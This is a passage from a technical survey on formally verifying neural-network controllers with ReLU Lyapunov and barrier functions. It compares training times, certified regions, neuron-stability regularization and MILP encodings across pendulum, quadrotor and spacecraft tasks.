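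A controller can also be too simple to stabilize a system. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 30·ReLU(x(t) − 0.9) + u(t), and we want every state between −1 and 1 to converge to zero. A linear controller u = −kx makes small states converge only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. But for any such k, the state 1 moves to 4.2 − k, which is more than 2, and keeps growing from there, so no linear controller works for the whole range.

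The controller u = −0.7x − 30·ReLU(x − 0.9) works because it turns the closed loop into x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). It needs two neurons, an always-active one for the linear part and one that switches at 0.9. No regularizer can make both neurons stable without breaking the controller, because a ReLU network with only stable neurons is affine over the region. Gradient descent may need more than the minimum number of neurons to find a good controller, which is a reason to train a wider network and prune it afterwards.

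### Training times from seconds to days

Dai and colleagues compared two training algorithms. One adds counterexamples to the training set. The other, the min-max algorithm, reduces the largest violation directly. After the solver finds the state with the largest violation, the algorithm fixes the binary variables at their values there and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. These constraints form a system of linear equations, which makes the largest violation an explicit function of the network weights that gradient descent can reduce.

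The table gives the sizes of the hidden layers and the average time until the solver found no more violations.

| Task | State variables | Controller | V | Dynamics | Growing training set | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 7, 7 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 10, 10 | none within 5 days | 65.7 hours |

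The min-max algorithm needs new MILP solutions for every gradient step, which probably explains why it was 27 times slower on the pendulum. On the 2D quadrotor, the two average times look similar, but the first excludes two of ten runs that hadn't finished after six hours. Counting each of those runs as six hours would raise that average to about 5,080 seconds. On this task, the loss fell steadily with the min-max algorithm but fluctuated wildly with the growing training set. The 3D quadrotor results come from only three runs.

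These times include all the training and every solver call, so they don't show how long a single verification takes. The number of binary variables rises by a factor of about 1.7 from the pendulum to the 2D quadrotor, and again from the 2D to the 3D quadrotor. The min-max time rises by a factor of 4.5 in the first step and 235 in the second. The number of state variables, the dynamics and the verified region also change, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of width.

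Training time depends heavily on the size of the region. Dai and colleagues kept the networks the same size and gradually enlarged the box, starting each round of training with the networks from the previous one. For the pendulum, training took a few minutes when the box reached 0.2π radians to either side of upright and speeds up to 1. It took up to three hours for a box 25 times as large, which covers a full turn and speeds up to 5. For the 2D quadrotor, the time rose from 20 minutes to a day. Training takes longer because a larger box loosens the bounds on the neurons and contains more states where the conditions can fail.

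### Ten neurons against a linear controller

A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard linear design. It linearizes the system near the equilibrium and uses the linear control law that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. Dai and colleagues compared an LQR with their ten-neuron controller for the 2D quadrotor by simulating both from 10,000 random starting states, using the original equations instead of the dynamics network.

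The neural controller brought the drone to a hover from 9,996 of these states and the LQR from 8,078. The neural controller succeeded wherever the LQR did, and both failed on the remaining four states. The random states came from a box with about twice the volume of the verified region, so the neural controller often worked outside the region the solver had checked.

Dai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The neural controller is piecewise linear, so it can do anything a linear one can, and its training accounts for the limits on thrust, which the LQR design ignores. The limits clearly matter, since the LQR commanded more thrust than the propellers could deliver in the states where it failed, and raising the limits let it stabilize many of those states.

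So we can't tell from the comparison how much of the advantage comes from the neurons. A linear controller trained with the same loss and limits might close much of the gap, but Dai and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test a wider neural controller. The ten-neuron controller failed on only four states, so more neurons could hardly have improved this score, though they might have made the drone settle faster or use less energy.

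### The cost of a small dynamics network

The drawback of small networks is clearer for the 3D quadrotor. Its dynamics network had a mean squared error of around 0.0001, compared with about 0.000001 in the other tasks. Dai and colleagues explain that a more accurate network would have been too large for their solver.

A mean squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. With this error, V may fail to decrease near the equilibrium, as it may with Xiang and Shao's smaller controller. The affected area can be large because a system usually changes little in one time step. For example, if the dynamics network gives x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) and V(x) = |x|, V decreases by only 0.01|x| per step, so an error of up to 0.01 leaves the decrease unproven for every state between −1 and 1.

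In the simulations, V always decreased along trajectories of the dynamics network, but it sometimes increased along trajectories of the original equations. The drone still reached its hovering position every time. Dai and colleagues point out that an LQR has the same weakness, because its Lyapunov function is valid for the linear approximation and can increase in the real system. The comparison is fair, but three days of computation still produced a proof only for an approximate model.

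The affine bounds of Wu and colleagues avoid this problem, but the solver then has to handle many cells instead of a larger dynamics network. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane (planar vertical take-off and landing, or PVTOL), Wu and colleagues divide the range of the tilt angle into 8 parts and the ranges of three velocities into 4 each. This gives 512 cells before any further splitting, each with its own program. The number of cells multiplies with every additional state variable divided, so this approach could become impractical for a 3D quadrotor.

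### Certified regions with bounded dynamics

Wu and colleagues tested their method on four tasks. In path tracking, a vehicle follows a circular track at constant speed, and in cartpole, a moving cart balances a pole. The table gives the size of the certified part of the region of attraction for their method and for two classical methods, an LQR with its quadratic V and a sum-of-squares program that searches for a polynomial V. Sizes are areas or volumes in the state variables' units.

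| Task | State variables | Verified box | Average time | Certified size | Share of box | LQR | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | ±12 | 8.1 s | 61 | 11% | 14 | 6 |
| Path tracking | 2 | ±3 | 9.8 s | 8 | 22% | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | ±1 | 0.9 hours | 0.021 | 0.13% | none | none |
| PVTOL | 6 | ±1 | 13 hours | 0.011 | 0.02% | none | none |

Every run of the neural method succeeded, but the classical methods took less than a second on each of the first two tasks. The path-tracking runs in the table started from an LQR controller. Starting from a controller trained by reinforcement learning gave a slightly larger area, 9, and took 14 seconds, after about 155 seconds of reinforcement learning.

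The certified share is tiny in the last two tasks. Geometry explains part of this, since even a ball that touches every side of a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it, but the certified 0.02% is far smaller.

The missing results for the classical methods don't rule out a simple V. Wu and colleagues checked those methods in continuous time with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, instead of their MILP verifier. When they used dReal in their own method, it also didn't finish on either task. For PVTOL, dReal found a counterexample to the LQR's V in a box of ±0.5, then ran out of time on a box of ±0.4. A certified set in that smaller box could still have been larger than the neural one, which has the volume of a cube from about −0.24 to 0.24 in each dimension.

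These results also provide little evidence about width, because Wu and colleagues report a network size only for the path-tracking controller trained by reinforcement learning, which has two layers of 8 neurons.

### When a quadratic V does as well

Ledesma Martin and Pauli used the same pendulum and path-tracking tasks to compare six forms of V. Five are neural networks with 321 to 342 parameters each, and the sixth is a fixed quadratic function. All six use controllers of the same size. The convex networks restrict some weights so that V curves upward everywhere, and an added norm keeps V positive.

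After a proof succeeds on the original box, the method checks successive rings around it, without retraining, until one fails. The "expanded" areas below include these rings. The times cover training and the proof on the original box, but not the earlier step in which the controller learns to imitate an LQR.

| Form of V | Pendulum: time | Area | Expanded | Path tracking: time | Area | Expanded |
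|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 11 s | 60 | 324 | 11 s | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| PLNet | 94 s | 132 | 821 | 107 s | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Convex network + 1-norm | 102 s | 50 | 256 | 65 s | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Convex network + squared norm | 196 s | 34 | 212 | 111 s | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Plain ReLU network | 101 s | 40 | 194 | 92 s | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| ReLU network + 1-norm | 158 s | 25 | 112 | 104 s | 7.4 | 8.6 |

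These are averages over five runs. One pendulum run with the convex network and squared norm failed, and it counts as zero in the average areas but not in the average time.

The quadratic V was by far the fastest, and only PLNet certified a larger area on the original box. After expansion, the quadratic V's area was more than twice PLNet's on path tracking but less than half of PLNet's on the pendulum. Expansion also narrowed the difference in speed, because checking the rings took longer than the first proof. The whole pendulum run took 159 seconds with the quadratic V and 259 seconds with PLNet.

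A quadratic V makes the solver's objective quadratic, which usually makes a mixed-integer program harder to solve. But this V had no neurons, so neither of its two copies added binary variables, and that probably outweighed the harder objective. The quadratic V also passed its first check in all ten runs, and only the controller had to be trained. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the speedup can't be attributed to fewer binary variables alone.

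On the same pendulum and box, the quadratic V certified an area of 60, and the neural V of Wu and colleagues averaged 61. On path tracking, the quadratic V certified 12.1, and their neural V averaged 8 or 9. The large advantage Wu and colleagues found over the LQR therefore doesn't seem to depend on a neural V. It may come from the trained controller or from differences in how they checked the two methods.

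The pendulum is an easy test, however. Its motor can deliver about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so the controller can overpower gravity. With a weaker motor, the controller might have to swing the pendulum back and forth to bring it upright, and a quadratic V might not decrease along that path.

In another experiment, Ledesma Martin and Pauli made V simpler without removing neurons. They varied the upper of the two quadratic functions that bound V in a PLNet. On the pendulum, PLNet certified an area of 262 when the upper function was 4 times the lower one, 147 at 16 times, and 64 at 1,024 times. On path tracking, the loosest setting took 867 seconds to train and certify, compared with about 45 for the tightest. Each setting was run only once, and the tightest needed three rounds on the pendulum instead of one. Still, the extra flexibility of looser bounds seems to have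 been a disadvantage overall on these tasks.

A more flexible V can also help. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* keeps the controller fixed, with three layers of 10 neurons, and compares two forms of V on a linear system with two state variables. A quadratic V took ten rounds and 9.8 seconds of solver time. A piecewise quadratic V, which depends on both the current state and the next one, took five rounds and 51.4 seconds but certified a larger region.

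With the piecewise quadratic V, the time per round rose from about 1 second to 10. Checking how this V changes requires following the closed loop for two steps instead of one, so the program contains the controller twice and has up to 60 binary variables instead of 30. This is one of the few comparisons in which the number of binary variables changes but the network stays the same. However, V and the verified region also change, so the tenfold increase doesn't isolate the effect of the extra binary variables either.

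### Experiments that vary the width

Schwan and colleagues came closest to testing width directly. They trained neural controllers with different numbers of layers and neurons to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which chooses each control input by optimizing over the next several steps. MPC is often too slow for cheap hardware, so a small network that behaves almost the same way is useful.

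Schwan and colleagues measured quality on a double integrator, a simple model of an object whose position and speed respond to a force. Their verifier proved closed-loop stability for some very small networks but failed to prove it for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. They attribute this to randomness in training and expect more careful training to fix it. If they are right, one training run per size isn't enough to show how width affects a controller.

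They measured solve times on a different system, an electronic voltage converter. The time to compute the largest difference between the network and MPC grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. But they trained these networks with a different procedure and weren't trying to make them accurate, so we can't match solve time to controller quality at a given network size.

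Schwan and colleagues recommend deeper networks over wider ones because adding layers increases what a network can represent faster than adding neurons to each layer. A deep network could then do the same job with fewer binary variables, but extra layers also loosen the bounds, which could cancel the gain. A fair test would compare deep and wide controllers that perform equally well, which Schwan and colleagues didn't do.

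Verification can sometimes handle larger controllers. In another experiment with the converter, Schwan and colleagues verified a controller with two layers of 50 neurons, about four times as many neurons as in the largest controller of Dai and colleagues. They used a version of MPC that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the control input, and proved that the network's error never exceeds 0.073. Encoding MPC adds binary variables, but the program contains no Lyapunov or dynamics network, so the controller can be larger. The system also has only two state variables, and its linear dynamics need no binary variables.

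None of these experiments varies only the controller's width and measures both verification time and control performance. Such a test would keep the system, the verified region and the form of V fixed, and train several controllers at each width. It would also need to count unstable neurons, because a wider controller could have fewer.

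## Keeping neurons stable over a whole region of states

The RS loss comes from image classification, where each check covers a small set of inputs around one image. A Lyapunov check covers all of B, and a regularizer can make too many neurons stable over that region. If it made every neuron in a controller stable over B, the controller would be linear apart from its clamp. V can't be linear, and with n state variables, at least n of its neurons have to stay unstable.

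### One image and a whole region

Xiao and colleagues define neuron stability for a single input and the changes allowed to it. For example, a neuron that detects a closed loop in the upper half of a digit may be on for every allowed change to an 8 and off for every allowed change to a 1. It is stable in both checks, but its state differs between the two images, and the classifier uses this difference to tell them apart.

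A Lyapunov check over B has only one set of inputs, so a neuron that is on in one part of B and off in another is unstable, however rarely it switches. If all of a network's neurons are stable over B, each one is an affine function of its inputs, so the network is affine on B.

For a controller, this means a linear control law followed by the clamp. That may be good enough, but then there is no reason to train a network, because gradient descent could adjust the linear law's coefficients directly, with the thrust limits included. The 2D quadrotor needs only 12 coefficients (two control inputs times six state variables). A regularizer is useful for a controller only if it stops partway, without stabilizing the neurons that improve the control.

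### How many neurons of V must switch

We can deduce from the Lyapunov conditions how many unstable neurons V needs in order to be positive everywhere around the equilibrium, regardless of how V is trained. We count each absolute value in the 1-norm term as a neuron and place the equilibrium at zero, inside B.

1. Close to the equilibrium, V can bend only at unstable neurons whose input is exactly zero there. Stable neurons are affine, and an unstable neuron with a nonzero input at the equilibrium doesn't switch until the state has moved some distance away.
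2. Take one of these switching neurons from the earliest layer that has any. Near the equilibrium, its input is a linear function of the state. The states where this input is zero form a flat set through the equilibrium, with at least n − 1 dimensions. On that set the neuron outputs zero, so it doesn't bend V.
3. Stay on this set and take the next switching neuron, going layer by layer. Its input is linear on the set, because the neuron before it contributes nothing there. Requiring this input to be zero as well removes at most one more dimension.
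4. After k switching neurons, a flat set with at least n − k dimensions remains, and V is linear on it near the equilibrium.
5. If k is less than n, this set contains a line through the equilibrium. V is zero at the equilibrium and linear along the line, so if it is positive on one side, it is negative on the other. This breaks the positivity condition, so k must be at least n.

V therefore needs at least 2 unstable neurons for the pendulum, 6 for the 2D quadrotor and 12 for the 3D quadrotor. Extra layers don't lower this minimum, because the argument proceeds layer by layer. The 1-norm term of Dai and colleagues meets the minimum if R is square, since |Rx|₁ then has n absolute values. V can still be positive even if the network term φ has no unstable neurons.

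In the copy of V at the next state, the same neurons switch again, unless the controller completely cancels motion in some direction in a single step. If every neuron in the controller and in φ were stable, the decrease programs for the three tasks would shrink from 52, 88 and 148 binary variables to 16, 30 and 52. The remaining variables would all come from the norms, the clamp and the dynamics network.

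Yarbrough and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network V is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium must be a corner where linear pieces meet. They enforce this by fixing the constants of all first-layer neurons at zero, so that every first-layer kink passes through the equilibrium. They also tried fixing the constants of only n neurons, but training was slower and less reliable.

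This design suits their verifier, which lists the linear pieces one by one, but it would make a MILP slow to solve. One of their pendulum networks has eight first-layer neurons, all unstable on any box around the equilibrium, although two would be enough for positivity. The RS loss couldn't stabilize them, because there are no constants for it to adjust. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar design for controllers, leaving out all constants to guarantee zero output at the equilibrium. Dai and colleagues get the same guarantee by subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium, which leaves the constants free.

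### Why the minimum may not be enough

The minimum concerns only positivity. V also has to decrease, and that can take more kinks. Suppose the closed loop is:

- x₁(t+1) = 0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂
- x₂(t+1) = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂

Each step turns the state by about 27 degrees and brings it 11% closer to zero, so every trajectory spirals in. But V = |x₁| + |x₂| rises from 1 to 1.2 when the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4).

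Choosing a different square matrix R doesn't solve the problem. Let A be the closed-loop matrix and H = RAR⁻¹. For V = |Rx|₁ to decrease everywhere, the absolute values in each column of H must add up to less than 1, so all four must add up to less than 2. H has the same trace as A, 1.6, and the same determinant, 0.8. Since the diagonal entries add up to 1.6, their product is at most 0.64. The absolute values of the other two entries then add up to less than 0.4, so their product is at most 0.04 in size. The determinant of H is therefore at most 0.68, which contradicts its value of 0.8.

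If all of φ's neurons are stable, φ can only add a linear term to V, which doesn't help either. If V decreased everywhere, so would V(x) + V(−x), which equals 2|Rx|₁ because the linear terms cancel.

Two more absolute values are enough. The function V = |x₁| + |x₂| + 0.7|x₁ + x₂| + 0.7|x₁ − x₂| falls by at least 3% per step from every state. Its level sets are octagons, which are close enough to circles that the rotation doesn't stop V from falling. Neurons in φ can supply the extra kinks, but only if the regularizer leaves them unstable. A strong penalty on φ could therefore make a stable closed loop impossible to certify.

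### Adding the RS loss to joint training

Joint training adjusts both the controller and V. A decrease program contains several groups of neurons that switch for different reasons. The RS loss needs separate bounds for each group and should apply to only some of the groups.

| Neurons | Bounds cover | Apply the RS loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller network | all states in B | yes, moderately |
| Clamp | the controller's raw outputs | no, a stable clamp never reaches the torque limit |
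| Dynamics network | B and the allowed control inputs | no, its weights are fixed |
| φ at x(t) | all states in B | yes, moderately |
| φ at x(t+1) | all possible next states | yes, with careful bounds |
| Norm terms | B and the next states | no, they have to switch |

With the dynamics network's weights fixed, a penalty on its neurons could work only by restricting the states or control inputs that reach them. One could instead apply the RS loss while fitting the dynamics, but a network with fewer kinks may be less accurate.

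The full procedure would be:

1. Choose a small box around the equilibrium and rescale the state variables so that each runs from about −1 to 1.
2. Compute bounds for the controller, pass them through the clamp and the dynamics to get a box of possible next states, and compute bounds for φ over both boxes.
3. Add up the violations of the Lyapunov conditions at the sampled states, the l1 penalty, and the RS loss for the controller and both copies of φ, each with its own weight.
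4. Update the controller, φ and R by gradient descent, then recompute all the bounds.
5. When the violations at the samples are gone, run the MILP verifier with tighter bounds. If it finds counterexamples, add them to the samples and return to step 2.
6. After a successful proof, enlarge the box and repeat, starting from the current networks.

Dai and colleagues already use a growing box, but without the RS loss. Their min-max algorithm could benefit the most from stable neurons because it solves new MILPs at every gradient step.

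Bounds widen along the chain, which affects how well the loss works. The table below uses the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u = −0.7x built from two neurons, and a φ that contains the neuron ReLU(x − 0.6). The last column shows the gradient of the RS loss with respect to that neuron's constant.

| Set of states | l | u | RS loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(t) between −1 and 1 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −0.345 | 1.06 |
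| x(t+1), interval arithmetic | −2.5 | 1.3 | 0.978 | 0.05 |
| x(t+1), exact | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.804 | 0.42 |

At the next state, the neuron is always inactive, but interval arithmetic makes it look strongly unstable. The loss is high, and its gradient is only a twentieth of the gradient at x(t). The penalty on the second copy would therefore have little effect on this neuron, and it is unnecessary because the neuron is already stable there.

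The loose bounds can also cause training to make the controller worse. The loss on φ at x(t+1) depends on the box of next states, which in turn depends on the controller. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of ±1.9 on the next state when u = −0.7x, but ±1.2 when u = 0. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by weakening the controller, even though setting u = 0 would widen the true range of next states from ±0.5 to ±1.2. To avoid this, one can use bounds that let the terms in x cancel, or treat the box of next states as fixed when computing the gradient.

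The rescaling in step 1 prevents the wide bounds that leave the RS loss with almost no gradient. Starting with a small box also helps, because a neuron that becomes unstable when the box grows a little has one bound just past zero. For example, if the box grows from ±0.5 to ±0.7, the neuron ReLU(x − 0.6) gets bounds of −1.3 and 0.1, and the gradient of the RS loss for its constant is 0.61, well above zero.

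However, the gradient moves the neuron's kink from 0.6 towards 0.7, just outside the new box. If this happens after every enlargement, the kinks keep moving out of the box and the function becomes linear inside it. Each step looks harmless, so it makes sense to track the number of unstable neurons and reduce the penalty when the controller or φ gets close to linear.

The timing of the penalty matters too. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random starting weights often fails to converge. They first train the controller to imitate an LQR, then train V with the controller fixed, and then train both together. The imitation phase would be a good time to make controller neurons stable, since the LQR is linear and the controller can match it without neurons switching. The penalty could then weaken during joint training, so that neurons can start switching where this improves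 control or makes V easier to certify.

### Dividing the region into cells

If the verifier checks B one cell at a time, neurons only need to be stable within each cell. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compute new bounds for each cell, so a neuron that is always on in one cell and always off in another counts as stable in both. The controller and V can therefore have different slopes in different cells, and the RS loss can penalize the average number of unstable neurons per cell.

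Dividing the region into cells works very well with one state variable. A first-layer neuron then has its kink at a single point, so if we divide the interval from −1 to 1 into ten cells, the neuron is unstable in at most one of the ten programs. With more variables, the kink is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface, and it crosses many cells.

Suppose we divide each axis into four parts, and a neuron's kink passes through the center of B at an equal angle to all the axes. With two state variables, the kink crosses 4 of the 16 cells, or 25%. With six, it crosses 2,584 of the 4,096, or 63%. So as the number of state variables grows, there are more cells to check and we can remove fewer binary variables in each.

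A kink parallel to the cells' faces crosses fewer cells, at most a quarter of them in any number of dimensions and none if it lies exactly on a boundary between cells. A first-layer neuron has such a kink if only one state variable has a nonzero weight into it. An l1 penalty encourages this by setting incoming weights to zero, so weight sparsity may help a verifier that divides B into cells more than one that treats B as a whole.

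Cutting B into cells can even remove the binary variables that V needs at the equilibrium. If V contains |x₁| + |x₂| and we cut B along both axes, neither x₁ nor x₂ changes sign within a cell, so the norm at x(t) needs no binary variables. But this only replaces binary variables with more cells. Cutting along every axis gives 4 cells for the pendulum and 4,096 for the 3D quadrotor, as many as the on/off combinations the binary variables would have represented.

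Shi and colleagues show how many cells a method needs if it relies almost entirely on splitting B into cells. They point out that earlier work on training with verified bounds dealt with small neighborhoods of single inputs, and that the same bounds become extremely loose over all of B. They start with a uniform grid and compute a bound on the violation in each cell. After every pass through the cells, they halve each cell whose bound is positive, along the axis that gives the lowest loss. This avoids a uniform fine grid, which would waste most of its cells on easy parts of B.

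| System | Variables | Cells at the start | Cells after training | Subproblems in the final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 58,080 | 68,686 | 12 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 58,080 | 2.3 million | 14,196 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 12,480 | 3.8 million | 17,940 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 46,336 | 19 million | 41 million |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 46,336 | 29 million | 154 million |
| 2D quadrotor with sensors | 8 | 44,032 | 20 million | 2.7 billion |

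In the last row, the controller sees only sensor readings, so the state includes the error in estimating the drone's true position and motion.

The number of cells depends on the task as well as the dimension. The pendulum needed 33 times as many cells with a weak motor as with a strong one. Dimension still has a large effect. A uniform grid of 2.3 million cells has about 1,500 divisions per axis in two dimensions, while one of 29 million cells has fewer than 18 per axis in six.

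Shi and colleagues also save the cells from training and give them to the verifier as a starting point. For the 2D quadrotor, this cut the final check from 144 to 49 seconds. For the version with sensors, the verifier took 0.8 hours with the saved cells but didn't finish within 12 hours without them. A MILP verifier could reuse cells from training in the same way.

A MILP verifier should need far fewer cells, because binary variables can handle the kinks that remain in each cell. Wu and colleagues started with 512 cells for PVTOL, on a different box. But Shi and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues later found an error in that experiment's implementation, and that training stopped working once they fixed it. The PVTOL result is therefore weak evidence that a few hundred cells are enough for six state variables. For larger systems, Shi and colleagues suggest that training could also split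 on whether neurons are on or off, which they leave to future work.

The RS loss would need one more change to work with small cells. Suppose a neuron ReLU(x − 0.55) has its kink in the middle of a cell from 0.5 to 0.6. Its bounds are −0.05 and 0.05, and its RS loss is −0.7605. Moving the kink to the edge of the cell makes the neuron stable but lowers the loss by only about 0.001, to −0.7616. Dividing the bounds by half the cell's width would restore the difference between the two losses. The slope loss of Han and Kim also avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on the size of the bounds.

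### Fewer linear pieces on a safety boundary

The closest measured result comes from certificates of safety instead of convergence. A barrier function b assigns a number to each state, and the states where b is zero or positive form a set that the system should never leave. This set must contain only safe states. At every state on its boundary, where b is zero, some allowed control input must keep the system from crossing. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU networks as barrier functions, with a penalty that reduces the number of linear pieces on this boundary.

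Their verifier finds every linear piece that touches the boundary and checks each one, so its running time grows with the number of pieces. The penalty works in three steps:

1. Select the training states where b is close to zero, as an approximation of the boundary.
2. Group these states into clusters. In the reported experiments there are five.
3. For each pair of states in a cluster, compare which neurons are on and which are off, and penalize the differences.

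To make the penalty differentiable, Zhang and colleagues replace each neuron's on/off state with 1/(1 + exp(−kz)), a smooth function of the neuron's input z that rises from 0 to 1, with the constant k setting how sharply. The clusters, like cells, avoid forcing the whole boundary into one pattern, which would make it flat and unable to curve around an obstacle.

The penalty was tested on a drone avoiding a tree trunk (three state variables) and a spacecraft approaching another spacecraft (six). The table shows the number of linear pieces on the boundary for three strengths of the penalty. It also shows coverage, the share of the safe region that the barrier function certifies, first with no penalty and then with the strongest one.

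| System and network | No penalty | 1 | 10 | 50 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 4 layers of 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 91.9 → 86.1% |
| Drone, 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 87.8 → 91.1% |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 98.6 → 98.6% |
| Spacecraft, 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 98.6 → 98.6% |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 16 | timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | not comparable |

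The weakest penalty had almost no effect, but the strongest removed 85% to 90% of the pieces for the two smaller spacecraft networks without reducing coverage. For the largest spacecraft network, verification timed out without the penalty. Results were more mixed for the drone networks, where one lost about 6 percentage points of coverage and another gained 3. In two other drone networks, the strongest penalty cut the number of pieces from 26 to 13 and from 116 to 98, and coverage rose slightly.

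Choosing the sharpness k involves a compromise much like the one in the RS loss. Raising k from 1 to 4 reduced the average number of pieces from 3,842 to 3,265, because the smooth function came closer to a true on/off state. At k = 8 the number fell to 1,984, but two of the three runs failed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to exploding gradients. A network can lower this penalty just by shrinking all its neurons' inputs towards zero, where the smooth function is always close to one half, but the falling counts show that training did more than this.

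Zhang and colleagues also report large speedups over other verifiers. For the spacecraft, their verifier took 9.8 seconds with two layers of 8 neurons and 60.1 seconds with four layers, compared with 179 and 299 seconds for an earlier exact method. For a system with eight state variables, it took at most 22 seconds, while the earlier method didn't finish in three hours. These comparisons use different verifiers on the same networks, so they don't measure how much the penalty contributed.

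The four-layer spacecraft network in the timing test had 4,918 pieces on its boundary and took about 12 milliseconds per piece to check. At that rate, 6,371 pieces would take about 78 seconds and 627 pieces about 8 seconds. By this rough estimate, the penalty might make verification ten times faster, if all pieces take about equally long to check.

A Lyapunov check would probably gain less from the penalty than a barrier check. V has to decrease throughout B, so the penalty would have to reduce the number of pieces everywhere, including near the equilibrium, where V needs kinks. A barrier function has no such point, and on its boundary it only has to separate two sets of states. Grouping nearby states and making their on/off patterns similar could still work for a Lyapunov check, with clusters spread across B.

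### An experiment that would measure the gain

No published experiment appears to have tested the RS loss in joint training of a controller and a Lyapunov function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's verifier would benefit from stable neurons, but their training loss contains only the Lyapunov conditions.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a suitable test problem, the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, in which a neural controller stabilizes a 2D quadrotor. A small ReLU network approximates the dynamics, and ReLUs are the only nonlinear parts of the closed loop, so a MILP can represent it exactly. Verifiers must check the Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen rings, where V lies between two levels. The benchmark's networks come from the training method of Shi and colleagues, so testing the RS loss would require training new ones with the same dynamics.

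The comparison would keep the architecture, the verified region and the MILP verifier fixed, and train several networks in each of four ways:

- with l1 regularization only
- with l1 regularization and the RS loss over all of B
- with l1 regularization and the RS loss averaged over cells
- with a linear controller in place of the network, trained on the same loss and the same thrust limits

For each one, it would report the number of unstable neurons in the controller and in both copies of V, the time to build and solve the programs, the number of training rounds, and the size of the certified part of the region of attraction. It would also have to count failed proofs and timeouts, since a penalty that makes V too simple could speed up the successful runs but cause more runs to fail. If the networks trained with the RS loss are no faster to verify than the linear controller and their certified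 regions are no larger, it would be simpler to train the linear controller.

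## How better solvers change the payoff

Most of the measured speedups from stable neurons come from MILP verifiers that use one binary variable for each unstable neuron. Newer verifiers use fewer binary variables or none, so a regularizer that stabilizes neurons may help less. It should still help somewhat, because each unstable neuron gives every exact method an approximation to tighten, a case to split or another linear piece to check.

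### Neurons that need no binary variable

In the big-M encoding, the binary variable keeps the solver from setting a neuron's output too high. If a higher output would only make the objective worse, the solver already keeps it as low as the constraints allow, so the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are enough. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses this idea in an encoding that writes each ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 and groups the neurons of the last hidden layer by the sign of their outgoing weights. Neurons with negative outgoing weights need no binary variable when the solver maximizes the network's output, and those with positive outgoing weights need none when it minimizes the output. Computing both bounds therefore takes half as many binary variables for that layer.

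This saving does not extend to earlier layers. A neuron there usually feeds several others, and raising its output may increase the objective through one of them and decrease it through another. Xu, Zhang and Du prove that these neurons still need one binary variable each, unless P = NP.

Their experiments cover only image classifiers, but we can work out the saving for the programs of Dai and colleagues. The decrease program maximizes V(x(t+1)) minus almost all of V(x(t)). Because the two copies of V have opposite signs, each neuron in V's last hidden layer needs a binary variable in only one copy, whatever the sign of its weight. The norm at x(t) needs no binary variables. The pendulum's program shrinks from 52 binary variables to 46, the 2D quadrotor's from 88 to 78 and the 3D quadrotor's from 148 to 128.

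A convex V could save more. If every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, a higher output anywhere in the network raises V, so the whole copy at x(t) needs no binary variables. The positivity program becomes an ordinary linear program. (This doesn't contradict the limit on earlier layers, which concerns networks with weights of both signs.)

Xu, Zhang and Du compared their encoding with the standard one on ten classifiers, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. Their encoding solved one to six more images per classifier and cut the average time for images that finished by 10% to 34%. On seven hard images with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it cut the time by 21% to 61%. The encoding doesn't reduce accuracy, but its gains are much smaller than the thirteenfold speedup in solving that the RS loss gave on one digit classifier. Stable neurons still help with this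 encoding because they remove binary variables that the encoding can't.

### Binary variables for selected neurons

A proof often doesn't have to treat every neuron exactly. LayerABS, the full verifier of Xu, Zhang and Du, works in three stages and moves on only when a stage can't settle the question:

1. Replace every unstable neuron with linear bounds and use no binary variables.
2. Use binary variables in the last two layers and linear bounds in the others.
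3. Use binary variables in all layers.

On six networks that classify digits, the verifier proved 483 of 600 images robust. Linear bounds alone were enough for 174 of them, another 283 needed binary variables in the last two layers, and the remaining 26 needed them in every layer. When only the last two layers have binary variables, making a neuron in an earlier layer stable doesn't reduce their number, but it removes an approximation that might otherwise force the verifier to use binary variables in every layer.

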